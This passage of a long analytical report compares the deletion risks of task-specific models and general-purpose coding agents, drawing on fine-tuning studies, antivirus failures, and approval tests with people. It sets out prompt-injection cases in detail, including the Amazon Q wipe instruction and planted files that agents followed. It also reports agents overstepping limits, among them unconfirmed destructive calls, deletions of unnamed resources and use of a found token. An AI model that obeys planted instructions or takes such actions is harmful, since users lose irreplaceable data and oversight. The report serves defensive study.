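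The fine-tuned model had mixed results on two benchmarks with functions outside its training data. It beat GPT-4o on API-Bank, 64.8 to 51.5 per cent, but lost on ACEBench, 78.6 to 85.1 per cent. When the researchers added ACEBench's functions to the training data, the model's ACEBench score rose to 81.9 per cent, still below GPT-4o's.

*Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) reports a much larger advantage for a model trained for one task. Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues at Amazon Web Services fine-tuned a model with only 350 million parameters on ToolBench, a large collection of tasks that use online services. It passed 77.6 per cent of the test tasks, while ChatGPT passed 26 per cent and Claude 2.7 per cent.

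The comparison is weak because the general-purpose models were several generations old and ChatGPT judged the answers in a way that did not require running the calls. Jhandi and colleagues warn that their model is closely fitted to ToolBench and may not do as well with other tools. Claude's very low score may also reflect trouble with the required format more than inability to do the tasks.

Specialised training also seems to matter less as models get larger. In *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* (2025), fine-tuning for function calls raised accuracy by 28.75 percentage points in a model with 2.6 billion parameters, by 8.34 points in one with 9 billion and by 0.83 points in one with 27 billion. A developer restricted to a small model has good reason to fine-tune it, but the result may not be more reliable than a large general-purpose model.

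### Comparisons on shell commands

Translating plain language into shell commands is closer to what coding agents do. Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025) tested this with 300 requests in *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*. They ran each model's command and a correct one in separate test environments, then compared the results. They had first checked an older test and found that 113 of its 224 items were invalid or duplicates, which makes earlier results in this field hard to trust.

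They tried fine-tuning small models on about 41,000 requests and commands and, separately, restricting the start of the same models' output to a list of Bash programs, such as `find` or `rm`. The table shows the share of correct commands for some of the models.

| Model | Parameters | Prompted | Restricted beginning | Fine-tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 12% | 19% | 37% |
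| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 17% | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 46% | 51% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 billion | 26% | 6% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 billion | 61% | 8% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | Not published | 74% | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-4o did best, with errors on 26 per cent of the requests, compared with 49 per cent for the best fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning helped some of the smallest models but made the seven- and eight-billion-parameter ones worse, possibly because the researchers' hardware limited how much of each model they could adjust. Some of the improvement was only in format. Software that extracted the command from the surrounding text raised the smallest Llama model's accuracy from 12 to 32 per cent without any fine-tuning.

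Westenfelder and colleagues didn't count destructive errors, but they describe one. When Llama 3.1 was asked to remove all the empty folders in a temporary directory, it wrote a correct `find` command and then added `rm -f /dev/null`. This damaged the test environment by deleting a special file that many programs depend on to discard output. The restriction on how the output begins would not have prevented this, because the command started with `find`, which was on the list.

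GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current general-purpose models are much better at writing commands. But not every wrong command is destructive, so a model that makes fewer mistakes overall could still make more destructive ones.

### Destructive calls before and after fine-tuning

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) comes closest to testing the safety claim directly. Kovalenko and Redchych built a simulated office with 18 tools for calendars, email and task lists, and marked the tools whose effects can't be undone, such as those that delete an event or send an email. They instructed the model to propose any such action and wait for the user to agree. They then counted how often Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, broke this rule before and after they fine-tuned it on examples of correct behaviour.

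The model was also tested in a simulated online shop whose tools were not in its training. The irreversible actions in the shop were paying for an order, cancelling an order and requesting a refund.

| Tools | Tasks | Unconfirmed destructive calls before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office tools, used in training | 498 | 94 | 0 |
| Shop tools, not used in training | 547 | 7 | 24 to 37 |

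The range in the last row covers two versions of the training data. With the office tools, fine-tuning eliminated the violations and raised the share of completed tasks from 53 to 99 per cent. With the shop tools, the fine-tuned models completed more tasks than the original but skipped the confirmation three to five times as often. They paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 tasks that involved buying something.

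Kovalenko and Redchych think the model had learned to ask before using particular tools, not before irreversible actions in general. They tried writing each tool's effects into its description and renaming some of the tools during training. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, a difference that could be due to chance. When they instead trained the model to decline requests that its tools couldn't serve, it got better at deciding whether to use a tool, but unconfirmed calls rose to 64.

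After fine-tuning, three other small models also made more unconfirmed calls in the shop, rising from 1 to 45, 2 to 6 and 2 to 39. Before fine-tuning, these models completed only 8 to 14 per cent of the shop tasks, so they may have made few unconfirmed calls partly because they did so little. That doesn't explain Qwen3-4B's record before fine-tuning, when it already completed 74 per cent.

Asking for confirmation also doesn't guarantee that a model acts on the right item. In one set of office tasks, two events had the same title and only the date showed which to delete. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B deleted the wrong one in 12 of 29 cases. The simulated user agreed to every proposal, including those to act on the wrong item, so requiring confirmation couldn't prevent this mistake.

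The study therefore supports the claim about specialised training only for familiar tools. Its largest model has four billion parameters, and a frontier model might still ask questions after fine-tuning. The count includes emails and purchases as well as deletions. Still, *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* offers a useful contrast.

That study, published in 2026, found that fine-tuning small models on one collection of tools also made them better at choosing tools in several outside benchmarks. Skill with tools may carry over to new settings more easily than caution does.

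### Training or a restricted set of actions

If a product built on a task-specific model deletes fewer needed files, that may be because of how the model was trained or because the product, like the photograph sorter described earlier, has narrow permissions. NVIDIA's argument for small models is about training, while much of the intuition that narrow systems are safe comes from the limits on what they can do.

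A few studies change the training but keep the available actions the same. Kovalenko and Redchych did this with destructive calls and found that the benefit of training disappeared with unfamiliar tools. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning in the same small models and found gains of more than 30 percentage points from fine-tuning, but the models only had to predict labels, not take actions. Valdes Gonzalez gave every model the same labels, but his fine-tuned models also differed from the general-purpose ones in size and design. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) warns of the same problem in its own comparison, where model size, training data and type of fine-tuning varied together.

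Other studies keep the model the same and change the form of its output. They show that a tighter format can make a model choose worse actions. The restriction that Westenfelder and colleagues used more than doubled the accuracy of one Llama model but reduced that of the larger Qwen model from 61 to 8 per cent. In *Natural Language Tools* (2025), models chose the right tool 87.5 per cent of the time when they could answer in ordinary language, and 69.1 per cent when they had to use a structured format. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol was 10.6 percentage points more accurate when it wrote its calls as a program instead of in the usual structured format.

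These experiments restrict how a model expresses an action, not what the action can do. For example, a program that can move files to the trash but not erase them could accept requests in any format. None of the studies tested how much harm such a limit prevents with each kind of model.

No published study appears to have counted destructive errors by both a task-specific model and a current general-purpose model given the same job and permissions. Such a study would give both models copies of the same folders and the same deletion tools, then count the needed files each model deleted and the obsolete ones it left behind. It would also need folders unlike those in the specialist's training data, because Kovalenko and Redchych found that the fine-tuned models became less careful than the original on unfamiliar folders.

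## What antivirus software shows about automatic deletion

For decades, antivirus programs have removed files from people's computers without the user's approval. They usually run with administrator rights, so they can remove almost anything, but they have one main job, finding and stopping malware (software written to do harm). Laboratories regularly count the programs' errors, and the worst failures are public, so there is much more evidence about antivirus programs than about other narrow systems that delete files.

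### How a scanner judges a file

Most scanners combine several methods. A signature is a pattern that identifies known malware, such as a particular sequence of bytes. Signatures are precise, but a malware author can often avoid one by changing the program slightly. A rule, or heuristic, describes suspicious features more generally, such as rewriting hundreds of documents in a minute. A classifier trained on large collections of harmful and harmless files can catch malware that nobody has seen before, but its developers may struggle to explain why it flagged a particular file.

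AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) shows how much protection each stage of checking adds. The Austrian institute tested 20 home products against 10,000 pieces of malware. The products detected an average of 91.2 per cent by scanning the files offline, and 96.8 per cent when they could also consult their vendors' online services. The testers then ran whatever the scans had missed, so that the products could react to its behaviour, which raised the average protection rate to 99.79 per cent. An internet connection can also prevent false alarms, because vendors keep online lists of files they know to be harmless.

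When a scanner flags a file, most products move it to quarantine instead of deleting it. Quarantine is a protected folder that stores the file in a form that can't run. This stops a malicious program about as well as deletion does. It doesn't make mistakes rarer, but the user can usually restore a file that was flagged wrongly. Quarantined malware usually takes up little space.

### How often scanners flag harmless files

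AV-Comparatives also scanned and ran a set of harmless files. The table shows how many false alarms each product raised in March 2026 and what share of malware it stopped.

| Product | False alarms | Protection rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kaspersky | 2 | 99.97% |
| Microsoft Defender | 3 | 99.93% |
| Bitdefender | 4 | 99.94% |
| Total Defense, VIPRE | 4 each | 99.91% |
| G Data | 5 | 99.94% |
| Trend Micro | 8 | 99.09% |
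| Avast, AVG, Norton | 9 each | 99.97% |
| Fortect | 10 | 99.95% |
| McAfee | 14 | 99.97% |
| ESET | 16 | 99.93% |
| Quick Heal | 16 | 99.50% |
| F-Secure, TotalAV | 19 each | 99.98% |
| Sophos | 19 | 99.59% |
| Malwarebytes | 23 | 99.59% |
| K7 | 24 | 99.59% |
| Panda | 54 | 99.17% |

The institute doesn't give the number of harmless files, so these counts can't be converted into error rates. Still, products with more false alarms weren't generally better at stopping malware. Panda, for example, raised 27 times as many as Kaspersky and let more malware through. Within a single product, a stricter threshold still reduces missed malware but increases false alarms, but some products are better than others at distinguishing malware from harmless files.

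AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) lists the name each product gave to each file it wrongly flagged, and some of these names suggest which detection method made the error. For two of Microsoft's three false alarms, the name ends in "!ml", which indicates machine learning. Of the names for Malwarebytes' 23 false alarms, six refer to AI or machine learning and eight refer to heuristics. Trained classifiers therefore cause some of the errors, but older methods such as heuristics also cause many.

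The products' errors also overlap. Half of the 20 products use a detection engine from Avast, Bitdefender or Avira, so an error in one engine can appear in several products. Fifteen of the products flagged a harmless package called Thinkgrinder, including some that don't share an engine. A second scanner from a different brand is therefore a weaker check than it seems. AV-Comparatives complains that vendors increasingly defend false alarms by pointing out that other products flagged the same file.

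The German laboratory AV-TEST found far fewer errors. *The best security solutions for Windows 11* (Selinger, 2026) reports that the laboratory copied more than 1.5 million harmless applications to each test computer in March and April 2026. Of the 14 products tested, 13 raised at most two false alarms each. The other, from EnigmaSoft, raised 15 and blocked two applications. Two errors in 1.5 million applications is a rate of about one in 750,000.

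K7 and Malwarebytes were among the 13, although each raised more than 20 false alarms in AV-Comparatives' test at about the same time. The choice of files probably explains much of the difference. AV-TEST's *Test Modules under Windows* says that the testers keep an archive of known harmless software and remove doubtful cases, such as password-recovery tools and commercial programs that record keystrokes. AV-Comparatives expects most of the false alarms it finds to involve rare files, some with fewer than a hundred users. Programs that companies write for their own staff are more like those rare files, so AV-TEST's figure may understate how often antivirus software wrongly flags them.

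Scanners are especially accurate on widely used software. AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026) reports that none of 16 business products raised a false alarm on common business programs. In a July test by SE Labs (2026), another testing company, products from Kaspersky, McAfee, Sophos, Norton, Avast and Microsoft all scored 100 per cent for handling legitimate software.

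These rates can't be compared directly with the 0.063 per cent of turns in which GPT-6 Astra did something seriously wrong. A scanner checks hundreds of thousands of files, most of them easy to classify, while a single turn by an agent can include many commands. If a scanner wrongly flagged one file in 750,000 and its errors were spread evenly, it would make an error on roughly half of all computers with 400,000 files. In practice, one error on a common file could affect nearly every computer while leaving the average rate very low.

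Periodic tests will usually miss that kind of error. AV-Comparatives says a test on one date is unlikely to find a false alarm on a file with hundreds of thousands of users, because vendors normally list such files as harmless or would quickly correct the mistake. But it warns that a faulty detection rule that affects a few rare files today could cause a major failure later.

### McAfee's update of April 2010

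On the morning of 21 April 2010, McAfee released update 5958 to its scanner's malware definitions. The update made the scanner mistake `svchost.exe`, a normal part of Windows, for a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. Krebs on Security (2010) notes that malware often injects itself into this program, so a scanner has good reason to check it. But US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an alert from the US government's computer emergency team, confirms that the flagged file was valid.

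A bad signature caused Windows XP computers with Service Pack 3 to restart repeatedly or lose their network connections, according to DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*. DShield also reports that the McAfee program companies used to update all their machines seemed to have spread the faulty file faster. The same program couldn't deliver the correction to machines that had lost their connections, so staff presumably had to repair many of them one at a time.

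Quarantine made the file recoverable but didn't keep the computers working, because a computer may need a file before anyone can restore it. Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* explained that users could install a small corrective file and then restore `svchost.exe` from quarantine. McAfee also released a repair tool that restored the file. Its instructions, reproduced in ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix*, warned users who saw the false alarm not to restart their computers before completing the repair.

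McAfee had tested the update before releasing it. Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* quotes a notice in which McAfee told business customers that its tests hadn't covered Service Pack 3 together with version 8.7 of its business scanner. 404 Tech Support (2010), a blog, reports a visiting McAfee engineer's explanation that a colleague had changed the test environment to match a government defence customer's systems and nobody had changed it back.

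McAfee estimated that the faulty update harmed less than 1 per cent of its business customers, and removed it from its download servers for companies within about five hours. In a comment on Krebs's report, Al Huger, who described himself as an antivirus vendor, wrote that such errors were the downside of more aggressive detection. A test on an ordinary computer with the missing combination would probably have caught this error, though he may be right about false alarms in general.

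### Microsoft Defender's rule of January 2023

In January 2023, a faulty update changed an optional rule in Microsoft Defender. The rule was meant to stop Office macros, which are small programs inside documents, from using certain Windows functions. After the update, it also matched shortcuts, the small files that open programs from the desktop, taskbar or Start menu. Defender deleted many of them on computers where administrators had set the rule to block.

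The programs remained installed, so losing the shortcuts was mostly an inconvenience. But correcting the rule did not restore them, and Microsoft had to publish a script to recreate the shortcuts for common programs. As in McAfee's failure, people had written instructions that matched the wrong files and the software followed them exactly, so it didn't take a trained model making a strange judgement to cause the damage.

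### One repeated error and many different ones

When an antivirus scanner wrongly deletes a file, it has mistaken a harmless file for malware. Its developers know this can happen and can test for it by scanning a collection of harmless files before releasing each update. Agents fail in more ways. In the cases described earlier, one agent deleted virtual machines that the user hadn't named, another followed folder links into live files, and another used a token it had found in an unrelated file. No single set of test files would reveal all of these mistakes.

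On the other hand, an agent's mistake usually harms one user or company, while a bad signature can affect every computer that receives it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 computers each have a one-in-10,000 chance per year of losing an important file. If the failures are independent, about ten computers lose a file each year. If they all come from one shared update, there is a one-in-10,000 chance each year that all 100,000 lose a file, and otherwise none do. Either way, the average is ten a year and a home user faces the same risk. For a hospital, the shared failure is much worse, because staff can't switch to another computer while technicians repair the first.

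But a shared failure can be easier to repair. McAfee could offer its affected customers the same tool because they were missing the same file, and other Windows computers had copies of it. An agent may delete a syllabus or a year of notes that exists nowhere else. McAfee could also prevent further damage by withdrawing one update file, while OpenAI changed the way Codex checks its targets. It made that change in August, after users had reported deletions in July.

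Agents that run on the same model can still share a weakness, as Codex's trouble with the `HOME` variable showed. If a company gave the same nightly clean-up job to an agent on every computer, with the same model and instructions, the failures could become more like McAfee's.

### Conditions for acting without approval

Antivirus software acts unattended partly because malware can do its damage in seconds. AV-Comparatives' test reflects this by giving only half credit when a product leaves the decision about a piece of malware to the user and the wrong answer would let the malware change the system. Disk clean-up is rarely so urgent. An old installer does no harm if it stays on the disk until the user returns, so the success of unattended scanners is weak evidence that a clean-up agent should also act alone.

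Outside tests give vendors a reason to avoid false alarms as well as to catch malware. F-Secure and TotalAV had the highest protection rate in AV-Comparatives' table, but the institute lowered their awards because each raised 19 false alarms. Its business award requires no false alarms on common business software and fewer than 50 on other harmless software and websites. Vendors sometimes dispute these results, arguing for example that a program is too new or has too few users, but AV-Comparatives generally rejects such excuses. No comparable award appears to exist for coding agents that leave their users' files intact.

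Vendors can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it in stages, sending it to a small share of computers first and watching for problems before sending it to the rest. If McAfee had started with 1 per cent of its customers' computers, the repeated restarts would probably have alerted it before most of the others received the update. Staging delays protection against new malware for the remaining computers. It also works best when a failure is obvious. If an agent deleted a folder that its user opens once a year, a trial of a few days might not reveal the problem.

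A trial is also weaker evidence about an agent than about a signature. A signature gives the same result each time it is checked against the same file, so a successful test on a common Windows file largely settles how the scanner will treat that file. An agent's commands vary from run to run, so its developer would need a much longer trial.

Responsibility was also fairly clear in McAfee's case, because the company had written, tested and distributed the signature itself. It apologised, and IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* reports that it agreed to pay reasonable repair costs. In the PocketOS case, different companies had trained the model, built the agent and carried out the deletion, and the customer had created the token. This division of responsibility gives each company less reason to pay for safeguards that would mainly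 prevent losses it can blame on the others.

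## Whether text planted by an attacker can cause a deletion

The deletions described in detail so far were accidents. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that cause the harm.

### Why a general-purpose model can be redirected

The model receives the user's request and everything the agent reads as one text. Markers show where each part came from, and developers train models to give a user's request more weight than text on a web page. But a model learns this distinction from examples, and nothing in its design enforces it. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) explains that an ordinary program reads the punctuation between pieces of data by strict rules, while a language model guesses its meaning. An attacker can therefore write text that the model mistakes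 for something the user or the harness supplied.

Training a model to follow instructions adds to the problem. A user may ask an agent to install a program by following the steps in the program's manual, so the agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in a file. It has to judge which ones serve the user's request. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe one attack template that worked, with small changes, in 21 of 41 test scenarios and on nine models. They suspect it worked so widely because of a weakness common to the ways developers train models to follow instructions.

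### The Amazon Q case

In July 2025 someone planted an instruction to wipe data in Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that runs as an extension to the editor Visual Studio Code. The attacker added it to the extension's public code on 13 July, according to Johnivan's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (2025). JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) says the added code started Amazon's command-line assistant and prompted it for commands that would wipe the computer and the user's cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version on 17 July, learned of the problem from security researchers on 23 July and released a clean version the next day, according to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025).

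*Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reports that the attacker was able to add malicious code because an access token had more permissions than it should have had. Amazon's release process then included the code automatically. AWS reports that the code reached users but changed no customer's systems because a syntax error kept it from running, so on this account the error, rather than a safeguard, prevented the deletion.

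Because the code never ran, the case can't show whether the model would have obeyed. Unlike in most prompt injections, the attacker altered the product itself, so the model would have received the text as a request from its own software instead of finding it in a file. Someone who can add code to a released extension could also delete users' files with a few lines of ordinary code. But an agent can search each machine for things to delete, so the attacker doesn't need to know what is there.

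### Planted text on websites and users' computers

Attackers have also planted instructions in web content that agents might read. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten examples found by the security company Forcepoint, including an instruction for coding agents to delete folders and their contents. The article doesn't report that any agent obeyed. Forcepoint's researcher says the danger depends on the agent's permissions, since an agent that can run commands is a much more useful target than one that can only summarise pages.

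Another security company, Forever Security, found a planted file on a customer's computer, disguised as engineering guidelines. The file contained instructions for Codex to install a malicious package, but Forever's software stopped the installation. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Codex followed the file in more than 90 per cent of Forever's own tests, most of which used a harmless substitute for the package. Codex follows such a file only in a folder it already trusts. Forever found Claude Code much harder to fool, but a different attack, which aimed to capture the user's login token, succeeded about half the time.

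Neither attack deleted anything, but once an agent runs an attacker's program, that program can delete whatever the agent's permissions allow. Forever, which designed the tests, sells protection against such attacks. Its figures measure how well the two attacks worked, not how often users encounter them.

### Tests of current models

Several tests from 2026 measured how well current models resist planted instructions:

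| Test | Run by | Measure | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic | Successful attempts | Three Claude models in auto mode: 0%<br>GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review: 5.83%<br>GPT-5.6 Sol in full-access mode: 19.03% |
| Attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker | OpenAI | Successful attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77%<br>GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
| 1,130 attacks collected by Gray Swan | Anthropic | At least one success in 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5: 2.0%<br>GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |
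| 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan | Gray Swan, with OpenAI | At least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5%<br>GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% |

Trajectory Labs did not share its scenarios with Anthropic. It tested Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions, as in Codex's Auto-review. All the models used the same browser connection, which left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

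The absence of successful attacks in auto mode is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems. Even with permission checks switched off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded in only 0.09 per cent of attempts on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to block. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate was about 70 per cent lower under Auto-review than in full-access mode, so Auto-review probably added much more to that model's protection than auto mode did to Claude's.

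In OpenAI's own tests, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23 per cent for Sol to 99.79 per cent for Astra, so successful attacks became about 18 times rarer. The attacker was GPT-Red, an automated system that OpenAI also uses to train its models against prompt injection, so Astra may be better at resisting GPT-Red's methods than other attackers'. On Gray Swan's attacks, the improvement was only about threefold. The two results use different measures, but the smaller gain is some reason not to rely on the 99.79 per cent figure alone.

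Dziemian and colleagues describe a public competition in attacking AI models, run by the security company Gray Swan and sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attack counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, also kept any sign of this out of its final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

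Newer models have since replaced these, and the later tests in the table reuse only attacks that had already worked on at least one model. Anthropic tested its Claude models without additional safeguards, but it tested competitors' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. The two tests also used different sets of attacks, and Sol's rate was 20.0 per cent in one and 27.0 per cent in the other. Opus 5's 2.0 per cent and Astra's 8.5 per cent are therefore not directly comparable.

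None of these figures shows how often planted text caused a deletion. Gray Swan's scenarios include destroying data, but the companies combine it with theft, unauthorised payments and other harms. Anthropic's examples of harm in the Trajectory Labs test are leaked data, financial fraud and phishing. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* lists erased home directories among the possible violations in an earlier Gray Swan competition, but gives no separate rate for them.

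The form of an attack can greatly change how often it succeeds. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive through the chat, compared with the 3.77 per cent in the table for attacks hidden in outside material. In another OpenAI test, the agent could open a simulated message board that encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed these instructions in 52 per cent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised that test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52 per cent, like the 0.05 per cent, is not an everyday failure rate.

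### Repeated attempts and new attacks

Attacks that rarely succeed can still be a serious threat if the attacker can keep trying. Anthropic gave Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 40 coding scenarios. Shade had practised on the same scenarios with earlier models. Only 0.56 per cent of its attempts succeeded, but it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, it would have succeeded in about 27 scenarios. The successes were evidently concentrated in a few weak scenarios, and an attacker who finds one can attack it again.

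When Anthropic added a scan of incoming material for planted instructions, Shade's success rate fell to 0.18 per cent and the number of scenarios it broke fell to four. Repeated attempts raised the success rate sharply against an older model, Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that an attacker succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one strong attack, 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with 100.

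In Gray Swan's competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of methods. Attackers can also develop attacks on one model and use them on another. Dziemian and colleagues took the attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where 44 to 81 per cent worked, depending on the model.

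Measured resistance also depends on the attacker's skill. OpenAI had GPT-Red and human testers attack GPT-5.1 in a copy of Gray Swan's competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for the human testers.

Trajectory Labs' test, which gave the perfect score, used attacks optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and nobody adapted them to the models being tested. Even if the 72 scenarios were independent, a result of no successes would be compatible with attacks working in about 4 per cent of similar scenarios, by the 3/*n* rule of thumb. The rule sets no limit on the success rate of a different kind of attack. Less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode, which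 Rehberger claims works 80 per cent of the time. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful code.

His claim and Trajectory Labs' result can both be true. A model can resist all the attacks in a test and still be vulnerable to one the testers didn't think of. An attacker needs only one method that works, and can keep using it until the developer finds and fixes the weakness.

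However, attackers outside a test usually know less than the people taking part in one. Participants in Gray Swan's competition could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. Anthropic adds that repeated attempts on a real system make detection more likely.

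But an attacker can plant text on a public page and reach every agent that reads it, rather than targeting one person repeatedly. If a hypothetical 100,000 agents read the page and the attack worked on 0.2 per cent of them, it would succeed about 200 times. The actual number could be far higher, or zero, because agents built on the same model share its weaknesses.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes Anthropic's recent results as a major advance, but also cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The progress makes a careless or outdated attack much less likely to work, but it is weaker evidence that an agent can safely read strangers' text while it has permission to delete something irreplaceable.

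### Changing a label instead of a task

Attackers can also deceive a task-specific model. If a program deletes every file that its classifier labels as malware or obsolete, an attacker only needs to get a file mislabeled to have it deleted. For example, an attacker who inserted a malware signature into a harmless file might make a scanner remove it. If the file belonged to the operating system, the result could resemble that of McAfee's faulty 2010 update.

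However, the attacker cannot give the classifier a new task. If a file contains an instruction to find a password or empty another folder, the classifier scores those words like any other data. The attacker can affect only files whose contents or properties they can influence, and can trigger only the action that the program attaches to the label. On a home computer, someone who can alter a thesis could simply overwrite it. The risk is greater where outsiders normally supply some of the data, as with a mailbox or a log of visitors to a website. One planted entry might cause a program to delete the whole file, including everyone else's data.

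Attackers can mislead general-purpose agents with false information as well as false instructions. The Hacker News describes experiments in which researchers left the user's task unchanged but falsified facts that the agent relied on, such as who had written a comment or whether a safety check had taken place. Coding agents then tried to run an attacker's command or accept malicious code, although the user still had to approve the step. Defences that look for hidden instructions mostly miss this kind of attack because the planted text contains none. An agent asked to free disk space could similarly delete a folder if it believed a false note saying that the folder had been backed up.

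A small language model fine-tuned to write shell commands shares some of this weakness. It reads free text, so planted words could change the command it writes. A different path after `rm` would be enough to delete the wrong folder. A fixed list of permitted commands would limit the damage, as it would with a general-purpose model.

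## Whether people catch dangerous commands they are asked to approve

When an agent has to ask before running a command, the user can stop a harmful deletion, whether planted text or an ordinary mistake led to it. But the user has to notice the danger. Anthropic tested how often people notice and published the results in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code.

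### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran if they did.

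The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode's approval classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
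| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands (89.6 per cent), only 6 more than the classifier alone. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, so those commands were probably harder for people to recognise too. Adding an inattentive person to a good classifier therefore provides little extra protection.

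The testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is a likely reason, though testers who got through 50 prompts may also have read less carefully than others from the start.

The testers were working on someone else's code and had no files of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than someone with important work on the machine. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also sells the product that the result favours. If the vendor's commands resembled those Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, 89 per cent would be too high an estimate for unfamiliar commands.

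The announcement doesn't include the number of harmless commands the testers refused. A tester who refused every command would have caught all the dangerous ones but made the agent useless, so a full comparison needs that number too.

Willison points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have got past auto mode. No independent team appears to have repeated the study. The result is strong evidence that quick approval by people with little at stake is a poor safeguard, but weaker evidence about how well an engineer would vet one change to a live database.

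### A test with everyday actions

People were considerably better at refusing unwanted actions in a smaller, self-funded experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Ting Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One of those seven would have permanently deleted an old work timesheet.

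One group of 34 people had to approve or block every action, using prompts that described it in plain language. They blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1 per cent of the required ones. Twelve of them approved deleting the timesheet.

Several differences from Anthropic's test could explain the higher rate. Participants read descriptions such as "delete an old timesheet" instead of shell commands, and they had only 18 decisions to make. More than a third of the proposals were out of scope, so attentive participants would soon have learned to expect them. The two studies also measured different things. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but would be welcome to many people. Excluding that call, participants blocked about 68 per cent of the unrequested actions.

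For a second group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants saw fewer prompts and should have refused most of them, but they approved 46.1 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3 per cent in the first group. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the shorter list made people more careful. The prompts described each action in the same words as before and didn't show that the model had flagged it as doubtful.

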